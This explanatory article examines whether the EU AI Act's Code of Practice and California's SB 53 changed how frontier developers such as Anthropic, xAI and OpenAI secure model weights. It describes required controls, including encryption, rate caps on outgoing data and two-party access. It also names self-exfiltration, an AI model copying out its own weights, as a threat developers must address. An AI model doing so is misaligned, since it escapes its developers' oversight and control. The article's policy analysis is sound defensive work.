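# Have legal duties changed how frontier AI developers secure their model weights?

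## What do the laws require developers to do about model weights?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without going through the company that trained it. Weight security means preventing outsiders, insiders or the model itself from copying or altering the weights without permission. Until August 2025, the leading developers largely set their own security standards for weights.

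Two laws now impose duties on developers regarding model weights. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the largest models since 2 August 2025, and most big developers comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 start to take effect in January 2027.

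Laws like these could change what developers write about their security, how hard the weights are to steal, or both. A company can rewrite its security policy without changing how it secures the weights, so a revised policy is only weak evidence that protection has changed.

### Why weights are worth stealing

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the standard analysis of model weight security, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Training a frontier model takes large investments in data, computing power and research, and a thief who copies the weights gets the product of all of them. RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

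Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who runs the stolen weights on private machines avoids these controls and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

Weights are easier to defend in one respect, because a company can keep them in a small number of places. In a follow-up report on algorithmic know-how, RAND researchers contrast weights with research insights, which spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

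The 2024 report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report grades defences on a scale of five security levels, based on which attackers they should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
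| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to reach any particular level on the scale, though the Code does mention the RAND report as one yardstick. The top level, SL5, is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes the attacker at that level as one of the world's most capable hacking institutions, with state infrastructure and skills years ahead of anything publicly known. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to bring American AI systems to that level.

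### The European duty and the Code

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk from the most capable models that is large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, though that threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The article does not contain the word "weights", but the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the act's preamble, lists model theft among the threats and gives "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" as a way to provide the protection.

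That leaves "adequate" undefined, and the Code supplies most of its meaning. Independent experts drafted the Code, the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and signing is voluntary. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text. Under Commitment 6, which covers security, signatories promise to protect a model well enough throughout its life to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. Under a separate commitment, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, so weak weight security could in principle hold up a release.

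A signatory starts by writing a Security Goal (Measure 6.1), which states which attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must cover at least "non-state external threats" and "insider threats", plus any "other expected threat actors", and take into account the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

The Code's glossary defines a non-state external threat as a group of outsiders roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. The glossary's insider threats include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, senior managers, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy out their own weights, which the Code calls self-exfiltration.

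The ten-person team closely resembles the attacker that RAND pairs with SL3, so the Code's minimum is around the middle of RAND's scale, but a signatory can meet its goal without adopting the controls RAND lists for SL3. The minimum does not mention states. The phrase "other expected threat actors" might cover them, since a developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights would seem to have to say so. But the Code does not define the phrase, and the developer decides which actors it expects.

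### The controls in Appendix 4

With the goal written, the signatory has to put in place security measures that meet it (Measure 6.2), including those in the Code's Appendix 4. Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a measure for reaching it. Some are ordinary corporate security, such as multi-factor authentication, filtering of suspicious email and regular software updates. The ones aimed at unreleased weights are more specific:

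- The company keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores weights, and gets an alert if anyone copies them to a device it does not manage.
- It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, to at least 256-bit strength, and holds the keys on a dedicated security chip.
- It decrypts them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not persist.
- While the model runs, it uses confidential computing "as appropriate", meaning hardware that isolates the data being processed from the rest of the machine.
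- It lets only the staff who need to be there into data centres and other sensitive sites, and inspects those sites for unauthorised people and devices.

The company also has to explicitly authorise each person and program that can reach the weights through software, and recheck the list at least every six months. It has to harden the software interfaces to the weights, for example by capping how fast data can leave. Weight files are large, so a cap lengthens the time a thief needs to copy them. The measures against insiders are background checks, staff training, isolated environments for running models, and checks for tampering in training data. The company tests its security with simulated attacks, bug bounties and periodic integrity tests of staff, and has a security team that monitors its networks and responds to alerts.

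This list is fairly concrete, and a company that lacked half of the measures would have substantial work to do. It is also flexible, because a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable. Outside security reviews are necessary only where the company's own expertise is inadequate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which is stricter than the everyday sense, but the developer is the first to judge what that means in its own data centres.

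### Models outside the commitment

Commitment 6 does not cover a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing something worse than what is free. The duty ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

Because of the exemption, older and weaker proprietary models fall out of the commitment each time somebody releases a stronger downloadable model. The comparison is between single versions of models, so one version can be exempt while a more capable version from the same company is not. The Code refers only to "capabilities" and does not specify how to rank two models that are good at different things. A model that is weaker at most tasks but better at finding software flaws would be hard to classify.

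Article 55 has no such exemption, so a company that has not signed the Code would have to persuade the Commission that a weak or openly released model needs less protection.

### What goes to the AI Office and what the public sees

Signatories give the fullest account of their security to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises developers of general-purpose models, in two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, a company's general plan for managing systemic risk, which includes a high-level description of the security measures it would need at each tier of risk. The AI Office gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days after the company gives it final approval.

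The other is the Model Report, which covers a particular model and is due by the time that model goes on the market. The Code requires it to state the Security Goal, describe every security measure in place and explain how the measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance such as the RAND report. The company must also justify any replacement for a measure in Appendix 4 and describe new or materially updated protections planned for the models it will develop over the next six months. Redactions are allowed only under national security law. The AI Office may tolerate a delay of up to 15 business days if it thinks the company is acting in good faith, and the interim report need not describe security, so a model can be on sale for three weeks before the regulator reads how its developer protects the weights.

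The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must include a high-level description of the security measures, but the Code does not expressly require signatories to publish the Security Goal. A signatory does not have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

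Much of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed description of defences would help people trying to steal the weights. But outsiders who want to know whether the Code changed anything have to rely on the less detailed set of documents.

### California's disclosure duty

SB 53 puts its main duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, counting its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, the seventh of which is the cybersecurity practices that stop insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased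 model weights" without permission.

That clause is the act's only rule on protecting weights. It does not specify an attacker to defend against, a list of controls or a security level. The act also does not define "unreleased", although the natural reading includes the weights of a model that customers can use only through the company's own servers. The framework must cover the developer's "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but does not have to cover smaller ones.

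SB 53 has force because it requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published frameworks. Before the act, a company that fell short of its voluntary safety policy risked mainly embarrassment. Now a large frontier developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies to a materially false or misleading statement about whether the company is following its framework, unless the company made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

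A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

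These rules allow a company to promise less about its weights, provided it follows whichever version of its promises is in force and publicly explains the change. The California Legislature was fairly open about the limits of its approach. Its findings describe the aim as more transparency and add that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### Reporting a theft

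The two regimes differ sharply in what they require once weights have been taken. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, which expressly includes the exfiltration of weights by an intruder or by the model itself. The five days start when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

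California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but its rule covers a much narrower class of events. Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If a spy copied a frontier model's weights and hurt nobody with them, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53, though the EU's five-day reporting deadline would apply. Since a competent thief would try to leave no visible harm, the California rule probably misses the cases that matter most for weight security.

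### Who has to comply, and since when

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. Meta is not listed, but the AI Act still applies to it. Under Article 55, a provider that has not joined the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act.

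| | Code signatories | Meta and other non-signatories | Large frontier developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | AI Act, Article 55, through Commitment 6 | AI Act, Article 55, through other adequate means | California statute |
| Models in scope | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | The same | Models above 10^26 operations |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
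| Penalties possible from | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation |

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes special rules for models on the market before 2 August 2025. The act as adopted gave providers of these models until 2 August 2027 to comply.

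The European duty carried no penalty in its first year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that the obligations applied from 2025 but that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. There was some reason to doubt that date, because the EU postponed other parts of the act in 2026 through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

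The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release of 31 July, confirmed that the AI Office would begin enforcement on 2 August, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported the start that day. In addition to imposing fines, the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

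The EU's fines can be far larger than California's. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider with EUR 10 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of up to EUR 300 million for an intentional or negligent breach, or for refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. The Commission must consider the provider's commitments under a code of practice when it sets the amount. California's $1 million fine is small for any company large enough for the act to cover, though fines for several violations could add up and a public lawsuit over stolen or badly guarded weights would bring further costs.

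### Compliance without better protection

A developer could comply with the Code and SB 53 without making its weights any harder to steal if, in July 2025, it already defended them against criminal gangs and dishonest employees with controls equivalent to those in Appendix 4 of the Code. To comply with the Code, it would write down a Security Goal, describe its existing controls and send the documents to the EU's AI Office. To comply with SB 53, it would publish a framework describing the same controls.

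A developer whose security falls below the Code's minimum has to add controls or find equivalents, and if it does, the law has improved its security. California sets no such minimum. On a plain reading of SB 53, a company with mediocre defences can satisfy the clause on weights by describing those defences accurately and keeping them at that level.

SB 53 may even cause a company's published commitments to diverge from its actual security practices. Because a company is liable for failing to do what it published, a precise promise ("two people must approve every export of weights") is riskier to make than a loose one ("we maintain strong access controls"). A cautious legal department might prefer to publish the loose version while the security team keeps following the precise one, which would make the published language vaguer without reducing protection. The same liability could also stop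 a company from quietly dropping a control it has named in public, which would preserve security without changing the documents.

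## What were developers already promising and doing before the duties applied?

How much the laws could change depends on what developers were already promising and doing in mid-2025, when the Code's duties began, and at the end of that year, just before SB 53 applied. By then the biggest American developers had been making public promises about securing their weights for two years.

### The White House commitments

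In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the third commitment, they promised to give access to weights only to people "whose job function requires it", to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", and to keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

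The Code later set out the same kinds of protection in far more detail. The 2023 commitments did not specify which attackers the companies should keep out or what counted as "robust", and the White House created no way to check compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of which were about weights, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

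Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The paper's abstract puts that average at 17% and its results section at 22.9%, compared with 53% across all indicators. The difference matches how Palantir is scored. The detailed tables give it full marks by default because it does not develop frontier models, while the abstract counts it among 11 companies that scored zero.

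Only five companies earned points on weights through their own documents:

- Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two of the three indicators each.
- Amazon and Google met one each.
- Anthropic was the only one of the five to document an insider threat programme.

All five later signed the Code. They averaged 53% on weight security, compared with 76% across all 30 indicators. The companies that matter most here were therefore weaker on weight security than on the indicators overall, but not as weak as the headline figure suggests. Many of the companies that scored zero have few valuable weights to steal, and Wang and colleagues call the commitment a poor fit for firms that mostly do not develop models.

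A zero also means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Anthropic, for example, did not get the point for limiting access because its policy discussed access tools without specifically mentioning weights. The companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements and had good reasons to keep some of them secret, so the study is a baseline for disclosure and a weak guide to how hard the weights were to steal. It is the cleanest baseline available for both laws because its evidence ends seven months before the Code's duties began and a year before SB 53 applied. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) repeated the finding that, of the voluntary commitments, companies had done least on weight security.

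### Seoul and the first safety policies

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. More joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 twelve had published one and six had promised one but not published it. One of the six was Mistral AI, which has since signed the Code. If Mistral has a model that poses systemic risk, the Code requires it to write a framework of this kind, though not to publish it in full.

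Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy earlier, in September 2023. The policy requires the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards when a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, or when the company cannot rule out that it has. Anthropic calls these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The security measures in ASL-2, the baseline, defend against opportunistic attempts to steal weights, and those in ASL-3 are meant to stop much more serious criminals.

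Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new version, points out that the old text dealt with "containment", which covered both theft by people and a model copying out its own weights, while the new text dealt only with security. The old policy had hardly applied the idea of containment at ASL-3, so the practical loss was probably small. The Code later included self-exfiltration among the insider threats that every signatory has to address.

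The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy includes a non-binding list of the security controls the company planned for ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key to access the weights, and their access would be temporary. Company devices would run only approved software. Anthropic would plant fake model weights to detect intruders and sweep its premises for listening devices. It said many of these measures were already in place.

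### Anthropic activates ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was applying the ASL-3 standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). That was ten weeks before the Code's duties began and seven months before SB 53 applied. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the stricter standard, though it had not concluded that it did, and described the step as a precaution that it might reverse.

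Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) identifies the attackers the standard was meant to stop. The table compares these attackers with the minimum that the Code adopted two months later.

| Attacker | ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | The Code's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies | In scope | Covered, up to a team of about ten professionals with EUR 1 million |
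| Employees without access to systems that process weights | In scope | Covered as insider threats |
| Employees who have that access or can request it | Out of scope | Covered as insider threats |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted attacks | In scope | Covered only if the developer expects them |
| State programmes that single out the company | Out of scope | Covered only if the developer expects them |

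The standard also left out about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic's public standard therefore already roughly matched the Code's minimum for protection against outsiders. It fell short on insiders, so this was one area where the Code required more of a company that was otherwise ahead of it.

Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and described four in some detail:

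- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic capped how fast data can leave the secure environment, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. If the weight files filled one terabyte and the cap were one megabyte a second, copying them would take between 11 and 12 days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not publish the rates.
- **Two-party control.** An employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically.
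- **Approved software only.** Company devices refuse to run programs that are not on a list, which blocks simpler kinds of malware.
- **Stricter review of code.** Changes to sensitive code need cryptographic signatures, and some need extra reviewers.

In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic also expected 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security. It put the actual share at 5.2%, including "security-adjacent roles".

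All of this is the company's own account. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the accompanying announcement, promises further work on the outgoing data limits and on defences against more sophisticated insiders. In the longer report, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work, which suggests that the controls did not yet apply everywhere. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested improvements. Still, the description is specific enough to establish that at least one developer had built substantial weight protection before either law required it.

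Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened security for new models after failing to rule out that the models could help someone make biological weapons. The models they cite, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, came out in the first week of August 2025, just as the Code's duties began. Work on their protections must have started earlier, so they do not clearly belong to the period before or after the law.

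### The late narrowing of ASL-3

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude more insiders from the standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded every insider compromised by a state and every "sophisticated" insider, which it defined as anyone who had persistent access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access.

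Anthropic called the revision minor. Whether it was depends on how many employees have that kind of access, and Anthropic did not give a number. At a company whose main work is training models, they could be a large part of the technical staff. An outside thief would also most want to take over these employees' accounts. Anthropic had stopped promising that its protection against this group was strong enough, but it still had some protection, because two-party control makes theft harder for them.

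The timing suggests that the controls ready in May met the new standard and might not have met the old one, but no public evidence settles this. The episode does show that a voluntary policy did little to bind Anthropic, since the company could change the standard shortly before having to meet it and face no penalty. SB 53 would have allowed the same change with a published justification, and Anthropic had voluntarily published the new text and a short description of the change.

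### What other companies' frameworks contained

Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' promises more broadly, scoring the twelve frameworks published by late 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. The median framework scored 18% overall, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low totals.

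Security scores varied widely. Amazon scored 74% for describing its controls in nearly three pages that named particular encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver 0%. xAI's framework stated only that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

The researchers also scored how clearly each framework specified how much security a model needs as it becomes more capable, and the ranking changed. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, got 90%, although the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write its framework. Google DeepMind and Meta got 75% each, and OpenAI got 10%. Meta had a fairly clear target but hardly described how it would reach it, while OpenAI described controls without stating what level of protection would be enough. The Code requires companies to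 describe both the target and the measures for reaching it, so most had to add at least something to their frameworks.

There was less evidence that the controls worked. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, for using mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outside verification, and each scored 25% for it.

These scores cannot be compared with those in the White House study to measure progress, because the two teams read different documents and used different criteria. Amazon, for example, met one of three indicators in the White House study and came first in this one. Both studies scored only what companies had written.

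In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared companies' frameworks directly with the text of the Code, including Commitment 6. It found no public framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Its entries for the other five companies are short but dated.

| Developer | Date of framework | Code's duties in force? | Weight security, as the institute describes it |
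|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | No | Security controls given only as illustrative examples |
| Anthropic | 14 May 2025 | No | Attackers in and out of scope clearly defined, with requirements for access controls, monitoring and audits |
| Meta | 14 July 2025 | No | No fixed set of mitigations |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | Yes | Safety training, prompts and filters, none of which protects weights |
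| Google DeepMind | 22 September 2025 | Yes | Security levels based on RAND's scale, without specific controls |

All five documents predate the application of SB 53. Stelling and colleagues also scored the August version of xAI's framework and the September version of Google DeepMind's, which both date from after the Code's duties began. For Anthropic, they used the May 2025 policy and left out a separate compliance framework that the company published in December. Both assessments are sound baselines for California. They are also good baselines for the Code when assessing OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not xAI or Google DeepMind.

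### The anticipation problem

Documents from before August 2025 may already partly reflect the law's influence, because companies knew the duties were coming. The EU adopted the AI Act, including Article 55, in 2024. The Code's drafters released a first draft in November 2024, a third in March 2025, and the final text in July. A company that expected to sign had good reason to start early, since new security systems take months to build.

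If companies prepare for a law before it applies, a before-and-after comparison will understate its effect. Suppose a company's security would have stood at 50 on a scale of 100 without the law, but preparing for the law raised it to 60 by July 2025, and it reached 70 over the following year. Comparing security in July 2025 with security a year later would show a gain of 10 points, although the law actually raised it by 20.

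Anthropic's list of October 2024 provides an earlier baseline that avoids this problem, because it came out a month before the Code's first draft. The list includes two-party control, which Anthropic had already discussed in a July 2023 post, and the restriction to approved software. The Code's text cannot have caused either of them. However, the AI Act was already law when the list came out, and Anthropic wrote there that its security reviews would take "regulations and statutes" into account, among other things.

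It is harder to tell whether the law prompted the limits on outgoing data. They do not appear in the October 2024 list, Anthropic had them by May 2025, and the final Code mentions a similar cap. Anthropic may have been preparing for the Code, or the drafters may have borrowed an idea that developers were already working on. Anthropic's explanation is purely about security, and the activation followed the release of a more capable model, as its policy required. Preparation for the law is therefore the less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

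Starting the comparison earlier also has a drawback. Models became more capable and more worth stealing between the end of 2024 and August 2025, so a comparison that starts in 2024 includes more of the law's early influence but also more of everything else that changed.

A baseline is harder to establish for SB 53. The governor of California signed it in September 2025, three months before it applied, and by then the companies that had signed the Code were already under the European duties. Their security at the end of 2025 is therefore a baseline for what California added to European law, but it cannot show what they would have done without any law.

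## How did the published security language change?

Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all published new frameworks. The first three explicitly tied theirs to SB 53, the Code or both. Most of the security language they added either repeats the laws' terms or describes controls that the companies present as already in place. The few new promises are mainly about paperwork, such as keeping a written goal or publishing an overview.

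A company can adopt legal vocabulary with almost no effort. A fuller description of existing controls gives outsiders more information and a regulator something to check, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal. A new promise can change what a company does if the company wasn't already doing what it promised.

### Three versions of xAI's framework

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, offers the best comparison because it published versions of its framework in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. All three date from after the Code's duties began, so they are most useful for seeing what changed around the start of SB 53 and around the start of EU enforcement.

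In the version dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) addressed weight theft in one sentence. It claimed that its security standards were sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, but listed no controls. The next sentence was about distillation, which copies a model's abilities without touching its weights, by querying the model on a large scale and training a cheaper one on the answers.

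xAI replaced this text on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. In the new version, xAI (2025) stated that the framework complied with the act. It adopted the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured, where xAI had previously used 100 deaths. It repeated the claim about non-state actors unchanged and added a sentence naming three controls on weights. It also gave "risk owners", the employees responsible for particular risks, the job of periodically auditing whether the company follows the framework.

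The last of the three took effect on 30 June 2026, a month before the European Commission could start imposing fines. It cites the Code and no longer mentions SB 53 (xAI, 2026).

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law named | None | SB 53 | The Code |
| Attackers named | A motivated non-state actor | The same | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and "other foreseeable actors" |
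| Claim about those attackers | Security is sufficient to stop them | The same | Security is designed to protect against them |
| Security standard cited | None | None | NIST 800-171 Rev. 3 |
| Controls on weights | None listed | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring | The same three |
| Outside review of security | None promised | None promised | SOC 2 Type II evaluations |

"Security Goal" is the Code's term, and xAI's June list of attackers closely follows the Code's, except for "state-sponsored actors". The Code requires a company to cover states only if it expects them to attack, so xAI either expects such attacks or chose to go beyond the minimum. Including state-sponsored actors is the most substantial addition in any of the three versions, but the category could cover anything from a contractor sending mass phishing emails to a dedicated intelligence operation. xAI promises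 to keep the goal in writing and review it every year, but does not promise to publish it.

NIST 800-171 is a US standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Citing it gives outsiders a concrete list of requirements to compare xAI with, which they did not have before. However, xAI wrote only that its standards were "adopted based on" the NIST document, not that they meet every requirement. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The company chooses which systems the auditor examines, and xAI does not specify whether they include the systems that hold its model weights.

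The June version also has a paragraph on giving staff the least access they need and reviewing that access regularly. xAI says these measures protect "personal data and user content", so the paragraph reads more like a privacy policy than a plan for protecting weights.

xAI also removed a claim. In August and December it asserted a result, namely that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor. In June it asserted only an aim. If a criminal gang stole Grok's weights, the earlier statement would be false, while the later one could still be true. The June version therefore covers more attackers but claims less about any of them. That suits a company liable under SB 53 for what it publishes, though xAI may simply have followed the Code's format, which asks for a goal.

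### OpenAI before and after May 2026

SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, but OpenAI did not release the document it now uses for this purpose until 28 May. Until then, its framework under the act was almost certainly the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary safety policy last revised in April 2025. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework. That defence would make little sense if OpenAI's framework under the act had been a different document. This evidence is indirect, however, because it comes from a dispute about compliance rather than a formal designation.

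If this is right, SB 53 did not change OpenAI's published security text for almost five months. OpenAI complied, or tried to, by using a document it had written five months before the governor signed the act.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May, has two legal roles. It is the company's frontier AI framework in California and, in Europe, the public summary of the fuller framework that goes to the AI Office. The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the older policy "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

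The table compares the security passages of the two documents. The entries for the older document draw on two Future of Life Institute comparisons of developers' policies, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026), and on the scoring by Stelling and colleagues.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law named | Written before either duty applied | SB 53 and the Code |
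| Attackers named | No clear level of protection | None |
| Standards cited | "Relevant standards" | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701; SOC 2 Type II |
| Controls | Illustrative examples | Measures described as in place |
| Outside review of security | Regular third-party audits, covering standards and identified threats | SOC 2 audits, ISO 27001 certification and other external assessments |

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and the three related standards deal with cloud services and privacy. None of them is specific to AI. The more specific material is a list of controls under four headings, which match headings in Appendix 4 of the Code almost word for word:

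- **Protection of unreleased model weights.** OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and controls access. It also controls access to the sites that host them and inspects those sites.
- **Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters.** Only authorised staff can reach the weights through software. OpenAI limits the rate of access and regularly reviews who has it.
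- **Insider threats.** OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, and looks for unusual activity. It runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default.
- **Security assurance.** OpenAI tests its controls with simulated attacks, scans for vulnerabilities and outside audits. It also promises incident response "27/7/365", presumably a misprint.

OpenAI's headings match the Code more closely than the text under them does. The public text omits Appendix 4's register of devices, dedicated chip for encryption keys and confidential computing, as well as the strength of OpenAI's encryption. The Code calls for rechecking access lists at least every six months, but OpenAI's text refers only to "regular review". OpenAI may have all of these controls and describe them only to the AI Office, as the Code would lead one to expect, so the gaps are weak evidence about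 its actual security.

Some of OpenAI's wording is also noncommittal. It calls the list "non-exhaustive" and writes that it "may" monitor and log the process of granting access to model parameters through software. It gives multi-party approval only as an example of its access controls, whereas Anthropic's May 2025 account described a second person's approval as a requirement.

OpenAI describes its controls but does not name the attackers they are meant to stop. It presents the controls as a way "to meet the goals described above", but those goals are general, such as protecting critical assets from unauthorised access. Readers therefore cannot judge whether the controls are strong enough. xAI's framework identifies the attackers the company has in mind but gives little detail about how it would stop them.

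It is also unclear how early in a model's life the new framework applies. OpenAI says its processes for assessing and mitigating risk cover only models it has deployed externally and some internal uses. But the security section's references to "unreleased" weights suggest that OpenAI also means to cover finished models it has not yet released, which would be attractive targets.

The most important difference from 2025 is that OpenAI now states that it encrypts its weights and screens its staff, whereas it previously gave examples of measures that might be appropriate. Those examples were hard to breach. The new statements are either true or false, and OpenAI has to comply with the document because it is the company's framework under SB 53. California's Attorney General therefore has more to check. The new text does not show that OpenAI introduced any of the controls in 2026, and a company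 of its size very probably had several of them already.

### Anthropic's separate documents

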